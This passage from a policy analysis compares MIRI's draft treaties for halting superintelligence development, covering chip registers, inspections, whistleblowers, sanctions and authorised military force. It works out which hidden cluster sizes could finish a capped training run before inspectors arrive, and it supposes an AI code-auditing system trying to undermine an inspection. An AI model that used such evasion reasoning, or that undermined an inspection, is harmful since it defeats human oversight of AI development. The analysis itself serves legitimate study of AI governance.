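States have 120 days to find all such clusters, move them to sites that inspectors can visit, and submit a register. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to one another. States must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Under the September draft the agency must have a chance to watch the move, and under the November draft the technical body has to approve it. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors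 certify its destruction, since someone could repair it.

Most large data centres would stay where they are, under their current owners. Scher and colleagues propose moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s into secure sites, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

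An appendix to the November agreement makes the 120-day deadline look unrealistic. Under its timetable, authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest, which have between 16 and 100, could take two years. A state that followed this timetable would be in breach of Article V on day 121. Scher and colleagues mention staggered deadlines as an alternative but worry that these would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

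Public information can help governments find AI chips, but it leaves large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large facilities. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million belong to owners in China or to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Governments could find more because they can demand sales records and question suppliers, but smugglers may not keep sales records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

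### Checking what the chips are doing

Once the chips are at a declared site, both drafts allow continuous checks on how their owners use them. Inspectors could work in the building, and tamper-proof cameras could film the equipment. Sensors outside the chips could measure power, heat and network traffic, and devices inside the chips could record what they compute. The operator would also declare the work it runs on the chips. The authority could rerun some of that work, and a different result would suggest that the declaration was false.

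Checks on whether training has stopped mainly have to distinguish it from inference, which means running a finished model. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a large model together must exchange far more data than chips that only run one. If inspectors connect the chips with slow cables, the site can keep answering users' questions but can't train a large model efficiently. The authority may also restrict how fast the chips work or which number formats they can use.

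A company that obeys a pause might want to keep using its chips for inference. If the authority can't tell whether training has stopped, Article VII requires the company to switch them off. To check while the chips stay on, the technical body could copy the half-trained model on the day of the pause and again a week later. If the parameters differ, training has continued. Matching copies are much weaker evidence that it has stopped, because the company could have sent another copy to a different site to continue training there, and neither draft has a rule about where a paused model must be kept.

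Military and intelligence data centres are a particular problem. The November agreement allows fewer visits by foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues expect this to make the agreement easier to accept, and they are probably right. But a government that wanted to continue training in secret would have good reason to do it where foreigners have the least access.

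Inference that a treaty permits could also become dangerous. MIRI judged in 2025 that existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. But Scher (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026) expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. Inspectors would then have to check what the models were working on as well as whether anyone was training them. MIRI did not know how difficult this would be and warned that it might become impossible if governments waited too long.

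The November draft adds remote deactivation to the list of possible methods. The Executive Council could use it to disable chips when nobody could verify that their owner was complying. Either the United States or China could block this on its own, as with the council's other decisions.

### Satellites, interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors at declared sites can't see what happens elsewhere, so both drafts also rely on national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Each state promises not to interfere with the others' monitoring or deliberately conceal its activities from them. The drafts encourage states to look for dangerous projects in countries outside the treaty, but don't require it. MIRI considered it unnecessary to require spying, because any state that understood the danger would want to do it anyway.

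Researchers are another source of evidence. Both drafts suggest interviewing people who have worked on banned topics or work in neighbouring fields, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. This is fairly practical because the number of people involved is small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. A secret training programme would probably need some of them, so it would be suspicious if several left their jobs at once and couldn't explain what they were doing now.

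The September draft would also monitor these researchers' "whereabouts", while the November draft mentions only their employment status. Tracking only employment is less intrusive, but it could miss someone who kept an ordinary job on paper while working on a secret project.

The clauses on whistleblowers are among the most detailed in either text. They protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith with credible information, including employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials, along with that person's family members and close associates. States must prevent retaliation of any kind, from dismissal to imprisonment, and a confidentiality agreement can't stop someone from reporting a violation. People can report through their own government or directly to the international body, and they can do so anonymously. States must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar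 protection and arrange safe travel.

These protections would work best for an employee whose company is cheating without its government's knowledge. If the government runs the secret project, the state that promised to protect the whistleblower also has the most reason to punish them. Asylum then matters more than protection against dismissal, but an engineer at a military site may not be able to leave the country. Mistreating a whistleblower is itself a violation, but other states would first have to find out about it.

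Neither draft requires states to pay informants. Scher and colleagues consider doing so, but note that some governments may see this as paying citizens to betray their own country. Scher's 2026 paper is more positive, and cites a programme through which the US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Payments on that scale might persuade someone to give up a very well-paid job at an AI company. They could also attract false reports, so the authority would have to withhold payment until an investigation confirmed the claim.

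### An international agency or two rival governments

The two MIRI drafts use similar methods but put different people in charge of them.

| | September 2025 draft treaty | November 2025 draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors declared sites | The agency | States, with the technical body coordinating |
| Interviews researchers | The agency | The United States and China |
| Provides auditors for high-risk organisations | The agency | The United States and China |
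| Approves a challenge inspection | A majority of the fifteen-member council | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Changes the yearly limit on challenge inspections | A majority of the council | The United States and China, by consensus |

In the September draft, the agency is the main verifier, and national intelligence supplements its work. This arrangement works only if states trust the agency, but it gives every member the same findings. If the agency reports that a Chinese data centre has stopped training, Brazil, France and the United States all receive that report from inspectors who work for none of their governments.

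Under the November agreement, the United States and China each run a verification effort built on their own intelligence services, because each is assumed to believe only what it has checked itself. The technical body must give both countries everything it receives, unfiltered, including chip registers, monitoring data and inspection results. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in having two independent efforts, since one country may notice what the other misses.

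The other parties get much less from this arrangement. Brazil would have to give the technical body the locations and serial numbers of its chips, and the body would pass them to the United States and China. Brazil would have no right to see the American or Chinese registers. If both countries said they had stopped training, Brazil would have to check with its own satellites and informants or take their word for it.

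Other proposals have weaker or less complete systems. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only the November agreement requires states to gather their chips into monitored sites. A 2025 plan by Miotti and co-authors has on-site inspectors, a register of chip locations and satellite surveillance, but no challenge inspections and no protection for whistleblowers. *Keep the Future Human* has a register and would let developers prove mathematically how they trained a model, but it has none of the methods Koopmanschap and Barten list for finding hidden chips.

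Miotti's 2023 treaty leaves its inspection rules for later, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies mainly on audits and chip tracking. Scholefield and colleagues' review describes a different approach, proposed by Robert Trager and co-authors, in which an international organisation would certify whole countries. A certified country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Certifying countries would require fewer international inspectors, but a certificate would only show that a country had suitable rules and generally enforced them, not whether a particular training run had stopped.

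### How a challenge inspection works

Suppose American satellites find an unregistered building in China that draws 12 megawatts and has far more cooling equipment than a warehouse needs. Under both MIRI drafts, the United States could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site modelled on a procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The council would look at the evidence and could ask for more before deciding.

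If the council approves, China has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Until they arrive, officials from other countries may watch the site and search any people and vehicles that leave it. The inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement, which should make it easier for a government to admit them to a site that holds unrelated secrets.

The inspectors need the approval of both China and the United States. To avoid delays, the treaty's staff keep lists of inspectors the parties have already approved. But neither draft covers what happens if a state approves nobody, or withdraws its approval while the inspectors are on their way. The 24-hour deadline covers only access to the site, so China could meet it and still reject every inspector. A default list of inspectors, used whenever a state failed to approve its own list, would remove this way of blocking an inspection.

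A country does not have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. That should be enough for a small country with a few data centres, but it might not be for the United States or China. If inspectors used all 20 visits on weak leads by June, an inspection prompted by a serious suspicion in July would have to wait until the council raised the limit. Reserving a few visits for emergencies would help.

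Under the September draft, an inspection needs the support of "a majority of the Executive Council". Read literally, that means eight of the fifteen members, even if some are absent or abstain. China could vote against the inspection of its own building, but it would have only one vote. The United States would need to persuade seven other governments, which might be difficult if its evidence came from secret sources it didn't want to reveal.

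Under the November draft, the council must approve inspections by consensus, and no rule prevents a member from taking part in a decision about itself. If the United States wanted a building in China inspected, it would need to persuade China, which could vote no without breaking the agreement. The United States could likewise block an inspection of a site in Nevada. Either could also protect an ally this way, while a country outside the council would have no vote on an inspection of its territory.

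### Whether national intelligence can replace an inspection

Scher and colleagues don't discuss this problem directly, but they might answer that the two countries' independent verification makes up for it. That answer is partly convincing. Both countries' inspectors check large declared runs before they start, declared sites accept continuous monitoring, and each country has satellites that can find large data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would have to use a smaller, hidden cluster or a military site.

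Blocking an inspection would also be risky, because the other country would treat the refusal as evidence of guilt and might respond with sanctions or worse. A government with nothing to hide would therefore have a good reason to let the inspectors in, especially if it expected to request an inspection itself later. The two countries might rarely veto each other's inspections.

Intelligence gathering is weakest at the sites where inspections matter most. Scher and colleagues accept that states may be unable to gather intelligence on a rival's work inside military facilities. A satellite can show that a building uses a lot of power, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model, running an old one or mining cryptocurrency. An inspector inside the building can see at once whether it is a data centre, and can then start to find out what it is used for.

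Intelligence is also a poor way to clear an innocent country. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had active weapons programmes. A similar mistake about a secret AI project could be very dangerous if the accused government refused an inspection in order to protect unrelated military secrets. The accuser would take the refusal as a sign of guilt, and no neutral party would have checked.

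Finally, a country's findings may not convince any other country. If the United States announced that China had resumed training, China would deny it, and other governments would have to decide which country to believe. The technical body couldn't settle the dispute because it couldn't enter the site without China's consent.

Independent verification is therefore a reasonable substitute for inspections of large civilian data centres, but a poor one for small or military sites. Excluding a council member from votes on inspections of its own territory could fix much of this. On a council of two, the United States and China could then each order inspections in the other's territory, and the limit of 20 a year would stop either from using them as harassment. It isn't obvious that either government would accept this rule, although both would face the same risk.

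### How much time inspectors would have

To estimate how quickly a cluster could break the rules, MIRI assumes that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than half-precision but about twice as fast on an H100, and that they run at 50 per cent of their maximum speed. Each H100 then performs about 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen perform 1.6 × 10^16, so 10^22 operations take about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Earlier examples assumed half-precision arithmetic at 40 per cent of maximum speed, so the same chips finish two and a half times as fast under MIRI's assumptions.

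| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When the November appendix expects authorities to register it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP more than eight times in the 24 hours a state is given to admit inspectors. The largest sites are now much bigger. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 megawatts as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. By that ratio, Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 950,000 H100s and could reach the cap in about 18 minutes if all its chips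 worked on one run. The real time may be shorter, because newer chips do more work for the same power.

A challenge inspection would be useless at a site like Colossus 2, and unnecessary because everybody knows where it is. The treaty would need inspectors already on site and limits on the chips' connections that make a sudden training run difficult.

The 24-hour rule is more effective against hidden sites than it first appears. A cluster needs about 11,700 H100s to reach the cap within a day, and satellites can reliably find sites of more than about 10,000. So almost any cluster that could reach the cap before inspectors arrived would be large enough for satellites to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need nearly twelve days. If a whistleblower reported it on day 5, inspectors could arrive on day 6 and find the run half finished.

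This assumes that the council decides immediately. Under the September rules, the council may spend 24 hours seeking consensus before it votes, and the accused state then has another 24 hours to provide access. In those two days, about 5,800 H100s could reach the cap. If the accuser first asked for an explanation, which the other state has five days to give, the process would take a week, and 1,700 H100s would be enough. Clusters of 1,700 to 10,000 H100s are therefore the hardest to catch, since satellites may miss them and they could reach the cap before a slow procedure ended. A state that suspected such a cluster should probably request an inspection before asking for an explanation.

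An inspection that came too late might miss the model, although it would still find the chips. Officials outside the site may search people and vehicles, but a finished model can be sent out over a network connection.

A cluster of 99 H100s would fall just below the size that the appendix expects authorities to register by day 100. If it went undetected, it could complete a training run that reaches the cap in about 118 days, or six such runs during a two-year search.

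### What verification technology can do so far

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: checking that monitored chips follow the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect current methods to be good enough for the first two tasks, largely because each has a crude fallback. If inspectors can't tell what a data centre is computing, they can have its power cut from a single point. If they can't track new chips, governments can stop production at the handful of factories that make them.

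There is no such fallback for hidden chips. As better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, inspectors have to find smaller and smaller sites, which look like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this part of verification will fail first, and that existing proposals give it less attention than the monitoring of known sites. They are optimistic about known sites, but they considered only whether the methods were technically feasible, left out consumer chips, and assumed that inspectors would have continuing physical access.

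That access is necessary because remote monitoring isn't ready. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that secure monitoring devices inside chips would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might take only months. A year later, MIRI knew of no significant progress. A software update could make existing chips report their location, but an owner could refuse to install the update, and a government with skilled engineers could probably defeat it. Location reporting would still be useful against smugglers and small companies.

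*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes what may be a better way to check where a chip is, which is to measure how long it takes to respond to trusted servers at known locations. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server, and several servers can narrow the area further. The paper classes this as a new use of existing technology, which sounds more hopeful than the "low" readiness that Barnett and colleagues gave to remote location tracking in July 2025. The two assessments aren't directly comparable, though, because a method that can catch a smuggler may not be secure enough to convince two rival governments.

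The location check can show that a registered chip has left the country, but not whether a chip that stayed there is training a model. Its promoters think export controls are a good place to test such tools before an AI agreement depends on them. This seems sensible, since a mistake in export enforcement would be much less serious than a mistake about whether a rival had stopped training.

Checks on research are less developed in some ways, though many need no new technology. Scher lists 28 of them and warns that some aren't ready to use and others may prove undesirable. Governments already know how to interview people, search buildings and place auditors in companies. The US nuclear regulator, for example, has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher also suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge whose appointment the host country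 had consented to. This would avoid relying on a government to investigate itself.

Other methods are much less certain. An AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would have to make sure the company had submitted all its code, nobody had tricked the system, and the system wasn't trying to undermine the inspection. Lie detectors are easier to use but have not been shown to be reliable. Scher would still consider treating their results as a reason to investigate someone further.

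Making the research illegal might do more than any of these tools. Scher guesses that effort on advanced AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. The figure is speculative and depends on whether people expect to be caught.

The remaining researchers could still make progress with little equipment. Scher cites a finding by Barnett that developers created about half of the algorithmic improvements in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster the MIRI drafts would monitor. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a researcher would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. But Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips.

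## What happens when a state refuses to stop

Inspectors may prove that a company has ignored a halt order, but they can't make it stop. If the company's government won't act either, the other parties have to get that government to act or end the training run themselves. Article XI of the MIRI drafts contains a dispute procedure that can lead to sanctions, and Article XII lets any party respond with sabotage or military force, which the drafts call Protective Actions.

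### From a complaint to a penalty

Suppose a Brazilian company is on day 7 of the 15-day run when the technical body orders a pause under the November agreement, and Brazil's government lets the company continue. Any party can send Brazil a notice of concern, with copies to the Director-General and the Executive Council. Brazil then has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the council to step in. The council may share what it knows, hold closed technical sessions, and have the technical body collect more documents.

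If the council decides that Brazil has broken the agreement, it can:

- require more monitoring of Brazil's AI activities, or restrict them;
- require Brazil to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend that parties take Protective Actions.

*Article XI Dispute Resolution*, MIRI's commentary on the September draft, explains that MIRI halved the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state to reply, and that even five may be too many. They probably are in the example, because if Brazil uses all its time, the dispute reaches the council on day 12, only three days before the model is finished. Scher and colleagues hope that the procedure is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they use force. But Article XI sets deadlines only for the accused state, so the council can take as long as it likes. A state that disputes a complaint also doesn't have to suspend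 the activity in the meantime.

The penalties also depend on cooperation. The council can order Brazil to hand over its chips, but a government that has just defied a pause may well defy that order too. The council can only "call for" sanctions, so each party decides whether to impose any. Cutting off Brazil's supply of new chips would be easier, because the technical body must authorise every sale. AI chips typically last only a few years, Scher and colleagues note, so an embargo would gradually weaken Brazil's AI industry, but it would not stop the run already in progress.

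Even so, these powers are stronger than those in some arms control treaties. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*, an analysis of the dispute clause in the nuclear test-ban treaty, points out that neither the treaty's council nor its conference can impose a settlement.

The procedure works very differently when the accused state is the United States or China, the council's two members. Brazil has no vote on the council, so the two can agree on a finding against it within hours. But "proactive" decisions require consensus, and a member can vote in its own case, as with challenge inspections. If an American company trained a model above the cap with its government's support, the United States could block the finding and therefore all four penalties. It could do the same for an ally. A lawyer for China might argue that a finding about past conduct isn't a "proactive" decision.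 That reading would avoid the veto, but it would leave the agreement with no voting rule for findings.

MIRI's September draft handles this better because a majority of the fifteen-member council decides whether a state has broken the treaty, and an accused member has only one vote. The United States would need other members' votes to avoid being found in violation. But a veto could still apply later, since MIRI suggests that the council could send its recommendations to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block a resolution.

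### A power to halt that needs no vote

Under Article XII, a party may act without waiting for the council once there is "credible evidence" that somebody is carrying out, or "imminently intends" to carry out, activities aimed at developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The target can be a government or a private group, inside or outside the treaty. The acting state may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military force. Neither draft defines credible evidence, and the state that wants to act decides whether the evidence is credible.

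A clause in Article II removes much of the protection that the words "aimed at" seem to give companies with modest goals. It presumes that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. If the hospitals in the earlier example trained their tumour model at twice the cap without an exemption, the law would treat them as builders of superintelligence. The Brazilian run is harder to classify because it stays below the cap, and it isn't clear whether defying a pause breaks one of the "limits" or only an order.

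Article XII restricts what the acting state may do. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state may not take territory or overthrow a government. It may use force only as a last resort, after trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, though sanctions rarely change a government's mind in 15 days. A state can also skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which could describe almost any training run.

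The acting state must also publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and when it will stop. It can delay the statement for security reasons and doesn't have to include the evidence. The action must end when the treaty body certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, when the target gives up or destroys its chips, or when the acting state decides that the threat has passed. Other parties promise in advance not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

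The council reviews each action only after it has begun. If it decides that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose the Article XI penalties on the attacker. Under the November agreement, the United States could block a finding against an American airstrike, as it could for an American training run. China could also block a finding against a Chinese airstrike, but Brazil could not block one against a Brazilian airstrike.

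The September text is almost identical, except that a majority of the council conducts the review and reports to the conference of all parties. Its *Article XII*, as published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires an attack to cease once "AIAI" verifies that the threat is over, but the treaty creates no body of that name. The name is presumably left over from an earlier version.

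Every party has the same formal power to act alone, but few countries could hit a data centre on another continent. Under the November agreement, the chip registers add to this inequality, because the United States and China would know where the chips are and Brazil often wouldn't. Scher and colleagues intend part of this. They write that gathering chips into declared sites makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable.

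### Whether self-defence covers an attack on a data centre

Article XII relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model isn't an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so the drafts depend on the idea that self-defence may require "pre-emptive actions". International lawyers disagree about how early a state may strike.

The nearest recent case is the Israeli and American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which was also an attempt to stop a technology before anyone could use it. Both countries invoked Article 51 in letters to the UN. According to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025), critics found that the American letter did not adequately address whether an attack was imminent. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) concludes that the strikes were not lawful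 self-defence. An analysis in Just Security rejects any right to preventive self-defence, as does a petition by a group of international law scholars on Völkerrechtsblog.

Some lawyers interpret the right of self-defence more broadly. Karnavas, in *The Israeli Strike on Iran*, quotes Judge Stephen Schwebel's dissent in a 1986 International Court of Justice case, where he argued that Article 51 of the UN Charter did not abolish the older customary right of self-defence. Samuel Moyn, a Yale law professor, says in JusticeInfo's *The right to self-defence* that states must have "some kind of anticipatory self-defence right". The United States, France and Germany also reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. But a right to strike an enemy who is about to attack is much narrower than a right to destroy a technology that might become dangerous.

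A more permissive test is whether a state has reached its last chance to stop an attack, even if the attack itself is some way off. According to a separate Völkerrechtsblog analysis, this test requires that the other side has irrevocably committed to attacking and that no later or peaceful opportunity to prevent the attack remains. The analysis finds no public evidence that Iran met either condition.

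A training run might meet the condition about timing. If the model will be finished tomorrow and copies could then spread anywhere, today may be the last chance to stop it. The condition about intent is a much bigger problem, because it isn't met in the case the treaty exists to prevent. MIRI's main fear is that a superintelligence would kill everyone against its makers' wishes. A government that builds one by mistake, while hoping to cure cancer, hasn't committed itself to attacking anybody.

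*Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) argues that the rules on force concentrate on how wars begin and how armies fight them, and neglect the peacetime development of technologies such as AI. Someone who accepts MIRI's view of the danger might therefore reply that the law is out of date. Lubin's argument is a good reason to write new rules, but it doesn't follow that states may use force in the meantime.

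AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* predicts that norms will adapt to strategic realities, although it concedes that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. A widely ratified treaty could speed this up by showing that many governments read Article 51 more broadly than most lawyers do now. The parties could also claim that they had consented to Protective Actions on their own territory. Neither argument would help much against a country that never joined, because a treaty can't take away a non-party's rights. The Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Security Council authorisation would be the safest legal route, but a permanent member could veto it.

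Other parts of Article XII fit existing law poorly too. The International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* puts the burden of justification on the state that uses force. Under the MIRI drafts, the attacker only has to publish a statement, and the target then has to persuade the council that the attack was wrong. Article 51 also requires a state to report its action to the Security Council immediately, a duty that neither draft mentions.

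The parties also cannot prevent a war by agreeing not to call an attack aggression. In 2026 Iran bombarded the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and hit data centres there. Just Security's analysis finds that the bombardment undeniably began an international armed conflict, and that the laws of war applied whether or not Iran had a right to use force. Those laws protect civilian buildings unless the buildings serve a military purpose, so an attacker would need to show why a commercial data centre was a lawful target. Article XII's promise to limit civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements" would not meet that requirement.

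### Why MIRI puts the threat in writing

Arms control treaties usually don't mention the possibility of an attack. Scher and colleagues state it because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and think a threat deters better when everybody understands it. Writing it down also lets them set limits, such as the ban on taking territory. They regard airstrikes as a last resort, but want them available against leaders who wrongly believe they would benefit from a recklessly built superintelligence.

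The idea of using force to stop AI projects predates the draft treaties. In a 2023 *Time* article cited in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a version that doesn't need a treaty, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each great power holds back because it expects its rivals to sabotage any project that threatens them. To avoid resorting to airstrikes, states could develop cyberattacks that poison training data, corrupt a model's parameters or interfere with a data centre's cooling.

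MIRI notes that such threats assume states can see dangerous progress coming and interrupt it in time. This may hold for a giant data centre but is doubtful for a hidden cluster of a few thousand chips. Interrupting the work also doesn't help once somebody has copied the finished model. A state that takes the danger seriously therefore has to strike early, when its evidence is weakest.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that leaders in a crisis might misjudge their chances because they would have huge amounts of AI-generated data to deal with and very little time. It adds that the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, both have nuclear weapons. Either might decide that bombing the other's data centres was more dangerous than letting a training run finish. If so, the threat of force would be credible mainly against weaker countries, which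 the council can already punish by consensus.

Critics also object to the threat itself. In a passage that AI Frontiers quotes, Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and colleagues call threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers replies that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because a country that pursues total dominance through superintelligence is itself behaving coercively. The reply is persuasive if the target is seeking dominance, but Article XII also covers a company that exceeds a training limit by accident, and in that case the reply is much less persuasive.

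The power could also be abused. A government whose AI industry had fallen behind could bomb a competitor's data centres, cite secret intelligence, and face a review only after the damage was done. Scher and colleagues recognise this risk and rely on the review to discourage it. Abuse would be harder if the treaty required the acting state to show its evidence to the council in confidence, and required a second or third government to agree to military force, though not to a cyberattack. Both requirements would delay action, though probably by hours rather than weeks.

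Even a justified strike could make the treaty harder to enforce. After the June 2025 attacks, inspectors lost access to Iran's nuclear sites and could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Opinio Juris. A country whose data centre had been bombed might likewise expel the inspectors monitoring its other chips.

### Leaving the agreement

A government can't restart its AI programme by withdrawing from the treaty. Article XV of both drafts allows withdrawal if "extraordinary events" have put the country's supreme interests at risk. But during the twelve-month notice period, the country has to help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or use dangerous AI after it leaves. It must send every cluster above the 16-H100 limit to approved hands abroad or permanently disable it. The same applies to advanced chip-making equipment.

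Once outside the treaty, the state would struggle to buy replacement AI chips, because the parties would normally refuse to sell it chips or the machines to make them. It could still face Protective Actions if credible evidence showed that it was working towards superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues say that these terms go beyond what they found in earlier treaties. They want to prevent one country's departure from setting off a race, and they hope that a disarmed country will give the others no reason to attack it. But a government determined to race gains nothing by following the rules, and would do better to keep its chips and break the agreement openly.

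The terms would therefore be hardest on governments that leave for other reasons. A country that left because it objected to foreign inspectors, or to decisions made only in Washington and Beijing, would still lose its larger data centres. The Netherlands would apparently have to give up or disable the chip-making machines on its territory, including ASML's. That is a strong reason to stay in the treaty, but it might also deter a cautious Dutch government from joining.

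The November version has another problem if the United States or China leaves. The Executive Council has to approve where a departing country's chips go, and nothing removes that country from the council during its notice period. If the United States were leaving, it could reject every destination that China proposed for its chips, although it would then have to disable them to comply. The text also has no provision for how a council of two would work after one member left. In the September draft, the treaty's agency approves the arrangements, so a departing country couldn't block them alone.

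Scher and colleagues accept that barriers to withdrawal may fail, as they did with North Korea's nuclear programme. Besides the shut-off switches and chip licences described earlier, they suggest that states could build important AI infrastructure in third countries. If one party withdrew, the host could confiscate or destroy it. This would work only if the host was willing to anger a great power.

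### A switch that many states can use

A proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence is meant to avoid both deadlock in a council and attacks by a single state acting alone. It extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by adding an international organisation that would gather most of the world's advanced chips into a few monitored facilities and develop AI there. Both the organisation and its member states could monitor and halt dangerous work.

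The organisation would respond to a minor violation by withdrawing a state's access to the newest models, and to a serious one by withdrawing access to all advanced models. For the most serious violations, it would reduce the state's access to computing power in general. Harsher penalties would need more votes. If these penalties failed, or if the organisation itself was the problem, member states could shut down the chips remotely. The suggested threshold is about 30 per cent of members, though it could be higher. In extreme cases, a single state could still attack a facility with missiles.

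| Way to stop a refusing state | Who must agree | Can the accused state block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Council finding, November 2025 draft agreement | The United States and China | Yes, if it is one of the two |
| Council finding, September 2025 draft treaty | Majority of the council | No |
| Protective Action, both MIRI drafts | One party | No |
| Remote shut-off, multi-sovereign proposal | About 30 per cent of members | No |
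| Missile strike, multi-sovereign proposal | One state | No |

With 50 members, 15 could switch off a project that the other 35 wanted to continue. This makes it very difficult for a great power and its allies to protect a dangerous project, and it lets smaller countries intervene. But 15 members could also shut down data centres to win a trade dispute. The parties would need a rule for switching the chips back on, or a minority could keep them off indefinitely.

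The multi-sovereign plan also differs from the MIRI drafts on where data centres should be. It puts them in remote areas so that a missile strike would kill fewer people. Scher and colleagues considered a similar rule but left it out, because many data centres are already near cities and they expect states could shut these sites down without much collateral damage. That seems reasonable for a cyberattack or a power cut, but the case for remote sites is stronger if the parties seriously expect airstrikes.

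Unlike a missile, a remote switch stops the chips without killing anyone, and the owner can later turn them back on. But it works only on chips that have the switch. If a country secretly built a cluster from unregistered chips, the others would have to choose, as under Article XII, between using force and letting the run continue.

### Enforcement in the other drafts

None of the other proposals described earlier sets out a comparable path from a complaint to the use of force. Until the parties to Miotti's treaty create its enforcement agency, cases of highly dangerous AI go to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member could veto any action against itself. CIGI's framework convention would probably leave penalties to a later agreement.

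The penalties for companies in *A Narrow Path* work only if a national regulator is willing to enforce the halt, so they are little help when the government itself refuses. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has a similar weakness, because it relies on each state to make its own developers pause. Scholefield and colleagues don't describe what would happen to a state that ignored the limits in Bilge's treaty.

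In *Keep the Future Human*, the United States warns that it might lift its own pause. This could persuade a rival that fears losing a race to stop. But if the rival still refused, lifting the pause would increase the amount of dangerous training.

In a LessWrong post, eva b introduces a newer proposal, a paper that recommends a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent superintelligence, without assuming that the superpowers will cooperate at first. Middle powers can't compete in the race or force a superpower to stop on their own. Their alternative is to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins, which eva b calls a "Vassal's Wager." A coalition would give them more bargaining power, but the states it most needed to stop would be outside the agreement.

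## What the drafts borrow from existing institutions

The MIRI drafts take most of their institutions and procedures from older treaties, and the commentary on each article lists its precedents. Many of these citations are accurate, but some name the wrong treaty or the wrong part of an institution. The drafts' most unusual power, an order to pause one particular training run, has almost no precedent in the treaties they cite.

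### The IAEA's Board of Governors

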